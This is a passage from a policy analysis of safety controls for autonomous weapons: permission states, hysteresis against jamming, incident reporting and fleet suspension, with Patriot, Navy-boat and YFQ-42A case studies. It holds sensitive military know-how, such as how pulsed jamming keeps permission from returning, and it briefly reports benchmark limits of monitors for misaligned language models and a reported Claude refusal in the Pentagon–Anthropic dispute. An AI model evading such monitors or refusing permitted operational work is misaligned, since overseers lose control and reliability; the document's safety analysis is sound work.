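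Gradually mixing control is of little use for the decision to attack, since a munition either attacks a target or doesn't. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) also notes that engineers find mixed control hard to certify formally.

A bigger difficulty is that a monitor can easily measure altitude and distance but has no simple way to check whether an object is a tank. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) explains that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks that could be used to check their answers. Run-time assurance is therefore much better at keeping a munition out of a village than at stopping it from attacking a tractor it has mistaken for a tank.

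### What the munition may do, and on what evidence

An autonomous weapon has no legal authority of its own. At any moment, though, its software allows it to take certain actions without fresh human input. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, calls this set of actions the permission state in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Oktenli proposes that officials decide before fielding what evidence each action requires. For the invented munition, the list might look like this:

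| Permission | Evidence required | If that evidence fails |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Two methods of finding position agree within 50 metres | Fly by compass and timer to a safe area |
| Sense | Camera works and the image is clear | Stop searching, keep flying |
| Track | The same object appears in every frame for three seconds | Drop the track, keep searching |
| Recommend | Ordinary and thermal cameras both indicate an armoured vehicle | Report an unidentified object, keep tracking |
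| Engage | All of the above; position inside the approved area; nobody within 500 metres; a working link, unless officials have cleared the area of civilians | Keep tracking, do not attack |

A single failure need not disable every function. If the munition loses satellite navigation, it may still track a tank by camera, but it must not attack, because it can no longer confirm that the tank is inside the approved area.

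Oktenli also wants each permission tied to the evidence that justified it. Suppose the munition gets permission to attack a tank, the tank drives behind a barn, and a tractor comes out on the other side. If the software treats the tractor as the same track, the old permission could carry over to it, so the munition should have to identify the vehicle again.

### Losing permission at once, regaining it slowly

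Oktenli's main argument is that a weapon should lose a permission as soon as the evidence for it fails, but regain it only after the evidence has been good for some time. If the same limit is used for removing and restoring permission to attack, a signal that hovers around that limit makes the weapon repeatedly lose and regain permission, which engineers call chattering. F3269 advises designers to prevent chattering but doesn't prescribe a method, and one of its standard scenarios returns control as soon as the output is back inside the same threshold.

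The remedy is hysteresis, which thermostats also use. A heater that turns on at 18 degrees and off at 21 doesn't switch on and off repeatedly around a single temperature.

Suppose the munition scores its navigation signal from 0 to 100 every second. Under the single-limit rule, it may attack whenever the score is at least 60. Under the separate-limits rule, it loses permission when the score falls below 60 and regains it only after 15 consecutive seconds at 80 or above. An enemy jammer now switches on and off for a minute:

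| Seconds | Jammer | Score | Single limit | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Off | 90 | May attack | May attack |
| 10–18 | On | 30 | No attack | No attack |
| 18–22 | Off | 85 | May attack | No attack: only four good seconds |
| 22–30 | On | 30 | No attack | No attack |
| 30–34 | Off | 70 | May attack | No attack: score below 80 |
| 34–40 | On | 30 | No attack | No attack |
| 40–55 | Off | 90 | May attack | No attack: still counting |
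| 55–60 | Off | 90 | May attack | May attack |

With a single limit, the permission changes six times, and twice it returns for only four seconds. Each time, the munition's position estimate may still be wrong because of the jamming that has just stopped. The munition could be over the village while its software places it over the fields. With separate limits, the permission changes only twice.

Under the safer rule, the munition may attack for 15 seconds of the minute instead of 38, and the jamming had already ended for good during 15 of the lost seconds. If a tank crossed open ground in that time, the munition could not attack it. A gun defending a base from drones can't wait that long, which is one reason Oktenli opposes setting one figure for all systems.

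A long wait also makes it easy for the enemy to keep the permission from returning. A one-second jamming pulse every 15 seconds leaves only 14 seconds of good signal in between, so the munition never completes the wait, even though the jammer is on for 7 percent of the time. Short pulses are also harder to locate than continuous jamming. The munition therefore needs another way to regain permission. It could match the ground below to a stored map, since radio jamming doesn't affect the camera, or an operator could give fresh approval if the link is working.

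Researchers working on civilian software agents have proposed a similar rule. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) describes a design in which reducing an agent's autonomy needs no authorisation, but a human must approve each increase. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes narrowing an agent's authority when its behaviour no longer supports the case for it, but its experiments did not cover this part. Oktenli's essay contains no test results either, but it proposes a practical test in which evaluators attack the weapon with pulsed interference and plot its permissions second by second. The Pentagon's testing manual already calls for tests under electronic attack, but according to Oktenli it doesn't make this plot a standard measurement.

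### Jamming to create a safe area

One objection is that if jamming stops a munition from attacking, the enemy will leave a jammer running beside its tanks. The limit would then protect the tanks as well as the farmer.

Oktenli replies that leaving the permission in place wouldn't defeat the jamming, because the munition would then attack on poor evidence. It would be better to plan useful work that the munition can do without attacking, such as following the tanks, relaying data, moving to a better position or returning. It might also keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several onboard sensors agree.

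How well this works depends on what the enemy jams. If the enemy jams only satellite navigation, the munition can still send video of the tanks to an artillery unit, so the enemy gains little. If the enemy also jams the radio link, the munition can't send the video until it flies clear of the jamming, and by then the tanks may have moved. That gives the enemy some safety, and whether to accept this depends on the losses that officials weighed when they set the thresholds. They could allow attacks without a link on an empty plain where infantry are facing tanks, and forbid them near the village.

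Officials should also avoid requiring evidence that an action doesn't need. If camera navigation is accurate enough to keep the munition inside the approved area, also requiring a satellite signal gives the enemy an extra way to disarm it.

### Weapons that lose contact with their commanders

The HALO Act, a pending U.S. Senate bill, would allow an uncrewed weapon that lost contact to attack only targets an operator had already chosen. The rule also covers "degraded" communications, which the bill doesn't define, so a weak but usable link might trigger it. The bill would mostly exempt supervised defensive systems from its senior review, but not from the communications rule.

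The rule also leaves some doubt about what an operator may select in advance, because it mentions "general classes or specific types of targets" as well as individual ones. A strict reading would require the operator to choose a particular tank or formation, but under a looser one, choosing "enemy tanks" before launch might be enough, and the munition could then keep searching for targets without a link. Congress would need to clarify this, because the looser reading would remove most of the protection.

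The opposing view is that forces cut off from their commanders have the greatest need for weapons that can keep operating. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical as the United States prepares for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on these weapons, holds that the necessary human judgement can come before launch. For example, a future air-to-air missile might search for its target with computer vision. A commander would authorise the use of force and an operator would fire the missile, but nobody could overrule it after launch.

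The argument is persuasive for that missile, which flies briefly and looks for aircraft in open sky, but weaker for a munition that circles for an hour, because a family may return to the farmyard after the commander made the decision. Horowitz accepts that setting matters. He suggests that autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield and that an autonomous tank is among the hardest cases. A sensible rule would let a weapon continue without a link for a fixed time, in a fixed area and against targets that tests show it can recognise. The HALO Act, at least on the strict reading, would forbid this even over open sea.

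### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Without a link, the munition has to check the quality of its own evidence. Dario and colleagues describe three kinds of monitor for this: one checks operating conditions such as position, one detects inputs unlike the training data, and one detects signs that the model itself is failing. Operating conditions are the easiest to check by fixed rules, but designers can still get the conditions wrong. The team found that only about 64 percent of the 12,212 training images for a runway-recognition system fell within the system's stated range of landing approaches.

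A detector of unfamiliar inputs might catch conditions that nobody thought to list, but the radar-image tests described earlier showed that unfamiliarity is a poor guide to accuracy. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) measured how much this matters for software that finds people in photographs, a task much like the munition's check for civilians near a target.

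Without a monitor, the software found 64.3 percent of the people. The researchers then added monitors that rejected doubtful images, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and measured the share of people found in the remaining images. Three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs raised that share only to between 65.1 and 65.5 percent. Most of the misses were in photographs that didn't look unusual.

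The team's own monitor compares the software's internal signals with those of a second, general-purpose vision model, and was trained on labelled examples of the software's mistakes. It raised the figure to 84.5 percent, but the software still missed about 15 percent of the people in the accepted images. In bad weather the figure rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 percent. Across six sets of unusual images, including the bad-weather set, cartoons and sketches, the figure averaged 34.2 percent. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test images that an enemy had designed to fool both models. Running the second model also takes computing time, which may be scarce on a small munition.

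Results for language models, which some decision aids use, are also modest. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested a monitor for misaligned behaviour. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, it caught 38.8 percent of cases, and adding two detectors of unfamiliar inputs raised this to 44.8 percent.

Benchmark scores understate how much false alarms matter in flight. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes a common measure, the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when it is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones. Suppose the munition checks one image a second at that setting and needs 15 consecutive seconds without an alarm to regain permission to attack. If false alarms are independent, it would have permission only 46 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 15) when nothing is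 wrong. A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would raise this to 98.5 percent, but a detector set that leniently would miss more of the images that should stop an attack.

An alarm from such a detector is still a good reason to withhold an attack while the munition scans the target again. The absence of an alarm is poor evidence that the target is a tank, so the munition should also have to meet the other conditions in its permission table. Programmes that rely on radar have less research to draw on. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, finds that researchers have studied these detectors relatively little in remote sensing and calls for more work on radar data.

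## Ordering, carrying out and lifting a suspension

A munition that loses permission to attack can regain it within seconds. Suspending a fleet takes longer, because somebody has to report the fault, decide how much to stop, and get the order to every unit. Engineers then have to show that the munition is fit to return to service.

### Reporting and sorting an incident

Suppose that one of the brigade's munitions hits a tractor in January and the operator sees it happen. Section 1501 of the pending House defence bill sets out a procedure for what should follow. The House Armed Services Committee's text defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system does any of these things:

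- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits
- materially degrades mission performance or reliability in real or realistic conditions
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm.

The tractor case is an incident because it caused harm. The battalion's launches at lorries probably count because they fall outside the approved mission, even if every munition hits its lorry. A rising error rate counts once the decline in performance is "material", which the brigade could define using its 6 percent threshold. The last item covers near misses, such as an attack on a farmyard that an operator calls off in time. Exploitable weaknesses also require a report, so a crew that discovers that plywood tanks fool the munition should report it before the enemy finds out.

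The department could not punish soldiers, civilian staff or contractors merely for reporting in good faith. It could still discipline a crew for what the report describes, so the battalion that launched at lorries would have some reason not to report it.

A designated official then sorts each report by how widely the department has to respond:

| Level | Example | What section 1501 would require |
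|---|---|---|
| Local | One battalion launches at lorries | A report, which the official sorts and includes in trend analysis |
| Program | A retrained version mistakes hay trailers for tanks | The official also coordinates any response, such as retesting or limits on deployment |
| Department-wide | Other services' drones and targeting software use the same faulty model | The department also writes a corrective action plan and validates that its measures are in place before operational use continues |

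The levels reflect how widely the response must apply, which may differ from how much harm the incident did. If a munition that only one program uses hits a school, the official could classify the incident as program-level, and the department would then need neither a plan nor validation. An army adopting this procedure should assign the highest level to every incident that kills a civilian or a friendly soldier. It also needs a rule for the period before the official assigns a level, because the section calls for "prompt" reports but sets no deadline. For example, the brigade could keep its munitions away from villages until the official has decided.

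### Who may stop the fleet, and who may overrule them

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), a pending bill, would require each high-consequence use of AI to have an identified decision-maker, or chain of decision-makers, with both the authority and the "practical ability" to pause or deactivate the system. A commander who is allowed to switch off a targeting program but has to wait for a contractor's engineer to do it lacks the practical ability. Before approval, the department would also need procedures stating when operators must deactivate a system. This comes close to requiring suspension thresholds, though the bill does not require numerical ones.

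An army could divide the authority like this:

| Person | May stop | Who may overrule |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The current attack and that crew's next launches | Battalion commander, after a check of the munition; nobody, if the target appears to be civilian |
| Brigade commander | Any use within the brigade | Division commander |
| Army safety authority | A function, a software version or the whole fleet | The minister or one named deputy |
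| Minister | Any system | Nobody in the ministry |

The brigade commander knows things that the safety authority in the capital does not, such as that a company has no artillery in range and expects tanks before dark. The commander is also responsible for the soldiers who will die if the tanks get through. But a commander who depends on the munition has a strong reason to explain away a bad result, and sees only one brigade's records. If four brigades each report one odd attack on a trailer, only the safety authority is likely to notice the pattern.

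An independent safety authority will tend to suspend systems too often, because it is blamed mainly for the suspensions it fails to order. After a munition hits a farm, investigators will ask the authority why it did not act. They are less likely to ask about infantry who died because a suspension kept the munitions locked in a depot.

It therefore makes sense for the safety authority and the commander to answer different questions. The safety authority decides whether the fleet still meets the terms of its approval. The commander decides whether the unit is in one of the situations for which officials set a higher limit in advance, such as infantry facing tanks without artillery. If neither answer permits the munition's use and the commander still wants to use it, the minister's deputy has to accept the risk in writing. An attack may leave no time to reach the deputy, so the rules could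 let the commander keep using the munition on open ground for 12 hours and report afterwards.

The safety authority should not report to the commanders whose weapons it judges, because they could press it to change its findings. If the minister delegates to it the power to suspend, it can still be part of the chain of command, which AI systems should respect under NSPM-11.

Every suspension order should record:

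- the time, place and software version
- the evidence, including attacks that nobody has checked yet
- which functions stop and which continue
- what the units should use instead
- the conditions for lifting the order and the date of the next review.

An order that overrules a suspension needs the same details, a signed reason and an expiry time. Units should also record what goes wrong because of the suspension, such as enemy tanks that get through and artillery shells that hit the wrong place. Without those records, nobody can judge later whether the suspension was worthwhile.

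### When delay counts as a risk

Pentagon policy now puts more pressure on officials who refuse to approve weapons that shoot down drones. The counter-drone memorandum of 28 September 2026 governs approvals, and its published summaries do not mention suspensions, but it affects anyone who wants to keep a doubtful system out of use. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk. Vincent also reports that the corrected version of 5 November has officials record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" and report them to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If an authority does not answer within 30 days, the requester takes the matter to the defense secretary's office.

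There is a good case for the memo. A needless suspension does harm, and the memo requires someone to record that harm. The existing rules were also confusing. In January, the DoD Inspector General (2026) identified more than 20 department documents on using counter-drone systems in the United States and its territories. Some contradicted one another, so a base commander could not follow them all when drones approached.

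A rejected request requires a signed explanation to the task force, but the five principles that ExecutiveGov lists do not require one for an approval. An official who is unsure will therefore find it easier to approve. The task force also coordinates the safety reviews while leading the effort to field these weapons faster, so it is less independent than the safety authority described above.

What the ban on repeat safety reviews covers depends on how officials read it. The department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, applies the ban to the same "system, configuration and use case". A gun with retrained software arguably has a new configuration, so a safety office could review it again without first proving a material change that creates new risk. The announcement also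 says the memo does not authorise compromises to the safety of the public or service members.

Officials must also use relevant approvals and test results from other parts of the government to speed up their own. This works when two bases are alike, but a gun that passed its tests in a desert could be approved for a snowy base without being tested in snow. The receiving base should compare its conditions with the assumption register before relying on those tests. The task force will keep a shared collection of hazard assessments and approved remedies, which could also help warn other bases quickly when one discovers a fault.

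The most useful provision for a suspended system lets officials issue interim or time-limited approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. A repaired gun could return to service at one base for 30 days, and the approval would lapse unless the results justified renewing it. The department should state that suspending a system when it reaches a written threshold is not a "denial" under the memo.

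### Reaching every copy

Most of the danger may continue even after most of a suspended fleet is in storage. Suppose the safety authority suspends all 400 munitions. The depot holds 250 and can lock them up the same afternoon. Battalions at the front have another 100, and a company that has lost contact has the last 50. If that company makes five attacks a day with a degraded munition, it will hit a wrong target about every three days, instead of every ten with a sound one.

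Software is harder to find than munitions, because one model can be built into several products. *Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld (2026)*, a law firm's analysis of a Pentagon order against the AI company Anthropic, warns that contractors may have to identify every direct or indirect use of Anthropic's products in government work. The army should compile a list of the AI models it uses in advance, recording each model, its version, the equipment that carries it and the unit that holds the equipment. The list should cover reconnaissance drones and training simulators as well as weapons.

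To go back to an earlier software version, crews need a stored copy, the equipment to load it and a way to check that it loaded correctly. Technicians should try it on a few munitions first, because it may not work with a replacement camera or another new part. Launch logs should record the software version used in every attack during the change, so that analysts don't mix results from the two versions.

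A unit that cannot receive orders needs instructions it can apply alone, such as "If snow is lying, search and report only." Engineers could also make each munition require a renewal code every 14 days, so that a suspension eventually takes effect even for crews who never receive the order. But a surrounded unit could then lose the use of its weapons when it needs them most, and an enemy could cause this by blocking the codes. A missed renewal, like a lapsed approval, should therefore restrict the munition instead of disabling it.

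A seller usually has no authority over a foreign buyer's army, so the sales contract should name the person the seller will warn and set a deadline for the warning. If a detailed warning leaked, the enemy might learn how to fool the munition, but without any warning an ally would keep attacking tractors. The seller can reduce the risk by sending the restriction first, such as "do not attack over snow", and explaining the weakness only to the buyer's engineers. Some buyers may reasonably keep using the munition because their alternative is worse, and others may have an older version without the fault.

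### A fallback that crews still practise

The suspension order should name a replacement, but crews who have relied on the munition for a year may be slow with anything else. S. 4656 would require fallback procedures before approval, but written procedures will not help much if the fallback is artillery and nobody has directed artillery fire for months.

The brigade could spend one day a month training without the munition. Officers would measure how long crews take to engage a target with artillery and count the wrong targets they choose, which would also give officials some evidence about artillery's error rate. Artillery will probably perform better in an exercise than in combat, because nobody is firing back.

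The replacement also must not have the same fault. If the munition shares a recognition model with the brigade's targeting software, replacing it with artillery that the software directs could lead crews to shell the same tractors. The crews would need targets from another source, such as forward observers with binoculars.

### The supplier's duty to warn

Suppliers may discover a fault before soldiers do. Under S. 4656, certain AI suppliers would have 72 hours to report theft of a model, attempts by foreign adversaries to gain access, a compromised supply chain or tampering with training data. They would have seven days to report serious security weaknesses and worrying model behaviour that they had not already disclosed. Congress would be notified within another seven days.

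These duties cover suppliers of "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose or other large-scale models that the defense secretary designates as significant for national security. The small recognition model in a loitering munition might not qualify. The bill's list also focuses on security and dangerous behaviour, so an ordinary drop in accuracy would count only if it posed a significant risk to operations or people. Section 1501 covers a wider range of performance problems and would protect contractors who report them, but it sets no deadline. The two proposals would work better together.

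Under S. 4656, the department would pass suppliers' reports to several offices, including the contracting officer and Cyber Command, but the bill does not expressly list the units using the model. An army can correct this in its own contract by requiring the supplier to report any accuracy fault to the safety authority within a day. The contract should also give investigators access to logs and model data, since they may be unable to find the cause of a fault without that access.

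### Whether the supplier may switch it off

Under the White House policy in NSPM-11, no company should be able to disable, degrade or materially modify a system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company therefore cannot withdraw a deployed model on its own.

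There are good reasons for this rule. A company does not know whether soldiers are under fire, and a remote switch would be an attractive target for enemy hackers. The ban on unapproved changes also helps safety officials, who might otherwise be monitoring a version that nobody had tested. But a supplier that is certain its model is dangerous may still have to wait for an official to respond. The government can reduce the delay by agreeing in advance on restrictions it will approve within an hour. That would comply with the memorandum, which requires approval before a system is disabled.

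NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. Ending a contract may leave nobody to repair a system, which can interrupt its use, so an agency should use the exception period to train crews on a replacement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the contract provision as largely a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

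The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic objected to their use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, the government designated the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

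The Pentagon was concerned that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cause deaths. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

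Anthropic holds that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that operational decisions belong to the military. *Axios' Anthropic (2026)* reports that the company told a court it has no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon has deployed. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee said updates need approval from the government and its cloud provider. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer found that the government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model, but that an appeals court still gave weight to the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates.

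A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August, and that ruling remains in effect. But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of the company as a supply chain risk under a different law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it.

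Whoever wins the case, a refusal learned in training can interrupt a model's use without anyone sending a command. The army should test for refusals before fielding a model and list them in the assumption register, so that crews know when to expect them. It should also not punish suppliers for disclosing limits. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that the designation could discourage developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

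### Finding the cause and testing the repair

The cause of the fleet's failure determines what the army has to do before lifting a suspension. If a battalion misused a munition that works properly, its crews need training and the software can stay as it is. If snow caused the errors, the army can wait for a thaw or test the munition over snow. If the model is faulty, the army needs a new version of it.

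Engineers should reproduce a fault before they claim to have found its cause. If a munition selected a tractor under a white tarpaulin as a target, for example, they could fly an unarmed one over the tractor with and without the tarpaulin. If it selects the tractor only when it is covered, the tarpaulin is a convincing explanation. If it selects the tractor both times, they need to keep looking. Sometimes they will not find the cause. The fleet might still return to service with restrictions if it does well in broad tests, but the order should state that the cause is unknown.

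The old version's test results do not show how a corrected version behaves. As with attacks in the field, it takes 149 trials without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that the corrected version's wrong-engagement rate is below 2 percent. The trials can be unarmed flights in which analysts record which target the munition would have attacked. Firing 149 live munitions would use up more than a third of the fleet.

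This test rejects many good versions. A version with a true error rate of 1 percent would pass only 22 percent of the time. The brigade could instead plan 236 trials and allow one error, which gives the same confidence. A version with a 0.5 percent error rate would then pass 67 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent under the 149-trial test. Officials have to choose the plan before testing starts. If they let an unrepaired version with a 2 percent error rate take the 149-trial test five separate times, it would have a 22 percent chance of passing at least once.

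The choice of trials matters as much as their number. Suppose the old version had a 6 percent error rate, with 4 points from attacks on tractors under tarpaulins and 2 from everything else. After the supplier retrains the model, it stops attacking covered tractors but begins attacking hay trailers, which adds 3 points and brings the rate to 5 percent. If testers fly all 149 trials over covered tractors, they may see no errors and approve a munition that is almost as dangerous as before.

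Testers should therefore draw most scenes at random from the conditions the munition will meet, and add separate groups for known weaknesses. A small group gives weak evidence about its condition. Showing an error rate below 2 percent separately for snow, caged tanks and farm vehicles would take 447 error-free trials in total. The munition must still find tanks, because a version that never attacked would make no wrong engagements.

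Section 1501 would not require all this. Even at its highest level, it would require the department to validate only that its measures "have been implemented", not that they work. Loading the new version onto all 400 munitions might satisfy that wording. The official could order retesting as part of the response, and should do so whenever the model has changed.

### Returning in stages

Even good tests can leave out something the front contains, so the brigade should not restore every use at once:

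| Stage | What the munition may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search and report, while crews log what it would have attacked | At most one wrong choice in 50 |
| 2 | Attack targets an operator has confirmed, away from villages | 50 checked attacks without an alarm |
| 3 | Everything the approval allows | Officials renew the approval after 30 days |

The munition attacks nothing in stage 1, so its mistakes there harm nobody. A version with a 6 percent error rate has a 19 percent chance of passing this stage, and one with a 2 percent error rate has a 74 percent chance. The stage is a useful extra check but would be too weak without the earlier trials.

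In stage 2, analysts should check every attack they can and start a new copy of Page's chart. They can make the chart more sensitive by starting the score at 35, about half of the 69-point limit. Two errors in the first 20 outcomes would then raise an alarm, whereas a chart starting at zero needs at least three. The chance of an alarm within those 20 outcomes is about 34 percent for a degraded fleet and 6 percent for a sound one. The operator's confirmation may hide some of the munition's mistakes, so analysts should also count the targets the operator rejects.

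Tanks may escape during the stage when the munition only observes, so officials could start stage 2 early on open ground near infantry who have no artillery. Officials can also skip stages when nothing about the munition has changed. After a thaw, for example, three mornings of snow-free photographs and a normal score on the reference images might be enough to restore full use.

The safety authority should lift a suspension it ordered, after the brigade commander confirms that crews have the right version and know the remaining limits. If the fleet is still suspended after the review date, the authority should name the unfinished test and the person responsible for it. Otherwise a sound munition could stay in storage for months because nobody booked the test range.

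## What happened when systems were stopped, or were not

Armed forces have disclosed few suspensions of military AI systems. The best evidence comes from four military cases, plus a grounded transport aircraft and a robotaxi company whose regulator had the power to stop its cars. None followed the whole procedure described above for ordering and lifting a suspension, but they show where such a procedure can go wrong.

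### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to misidentify.

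The Army set up its Patriot batteries in Iraq to face heavy missile attacks. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, the batteries operated largely automatically and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. In 30 days of fighting, the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The batteries fired at all nine missiles, clearly succeeding against eight and probably against the ninth, and none of the missiles did any damage.

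Early on 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, a type that Patriot crews were allowed to shoot at in self-defence. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command, the headquarters for the war, blamed a faulty identification transponder on the Tornado and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. The British defence ministry also cited the American troops' inexperience, their heavy reliance on technology and their lack of equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft, according to The Register (2004).

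There had been warnings for years. The identification system, which sends aircraft a coded radio signal and checks for the right reply, had performed poorly in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 about the dangers of automation in air defence, after hearing of close calls in the first Gulf War. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. In a July 2003 briefing, it conceded that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of their skills at tracking aircraft had weakened, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

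After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put the launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". The idea was sensible because it let commanders check each target again and kept the batteries available against real missiles.

The US Patriot air defence system failed again on 2 April 2003, ten days after it shot down a British Tornado. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

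The restriction depended on an officer remembering, under pressure, which mode the batteries were in. Switching them to semi-automatic would have let crews prepare to fire without firing, though they would have had less time to stop a real missile. Anyone who designs a restriction should test the order that lifts it as well as the order that imposes it.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units' operations, then barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get approval, so the order effectively took Patriot out of combat. No more missiles came, so the suspension caused no deaths, but the Air Force could not have known that when it gave the order. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

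Patriot's record looks much worse per engagement than per friendly flight. By Hawley's count, two of 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. That is 18 percent, three times the suspension threshold for the invented loitering munition. The rate per friendly flight was about one in 20,000. The Board added that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could kill somebody. Pilots would probably care most about the rate per flight, but an officer deciding whether to trust the next shot needs the rate per engagement.

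The remedy was also disputed. An Army board recommended that the officer who gave the order on 2 April be reprimanded for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases for a theory that traces military accidents to how armed forces buy and develop software. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from ARI, the advocacy group that wants a five-second minimum for human decisions, similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a system is fielded.

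The Patriot case partly supports that argument, since the system's automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. But the Army did improve matters after fielding by adding oversight of firing decisions and teaching crews to question the system's classifications. These changes helped but were not enough. Hawley reports that similar incidents kept happening in tests of later software, especially when a test departed from its script.

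### The US Navy's boat trials, 2025

In July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters, which obtained videos. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea built the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a video in which the moving boat approaches at high speed and rides up on a wave.

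The trials relied on a boat's own controls working reliably with autonomy software from another company. People familiar with the accidents blamed software errors and failed communication between the two, according to DroneXL (2025). There had been a warning a few weeks earlier, when a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. Rescuers pulled its captain from the water, and the captain declined medical treatment.

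The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, then indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied software for some of the boats. Dawn (2025), which carried the Reuters story, reported that the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause or the pause, so the terms for restarting the contract were not public. All these accounts rely largely on Reuters' unnamed sources.

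Pausing a contract stops payment or further development, but it does not by itself suspend the system, since the software may stay on boats that already have it. The collision also suggests a simple threshold for trials: if one boat stalls, every other boat nearby stops until somebody has moved it. Such faults ought to appear in trials, however, and a Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a competitive and iterative approach.

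### An uncrewed fighter, 2026

The best-documented pause of 2026 involved the YFQ-42A, a jet that General Atomics is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. One crashed soon after take-off from a company airport in California on 6 April. The crash destroyed the aircraft but hurt nobody. The company paused test flights the same day, before it knew the cause, according to General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026).

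The YFQ-42A's autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Engineers changed the software, and General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the accident together. Technical authorities then endorsed the changes. The company announced the return to flight on 21 May, 45 days after the crash, in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). Ground tests had continued throughout, so the restriction stopped only the dangerous activity.

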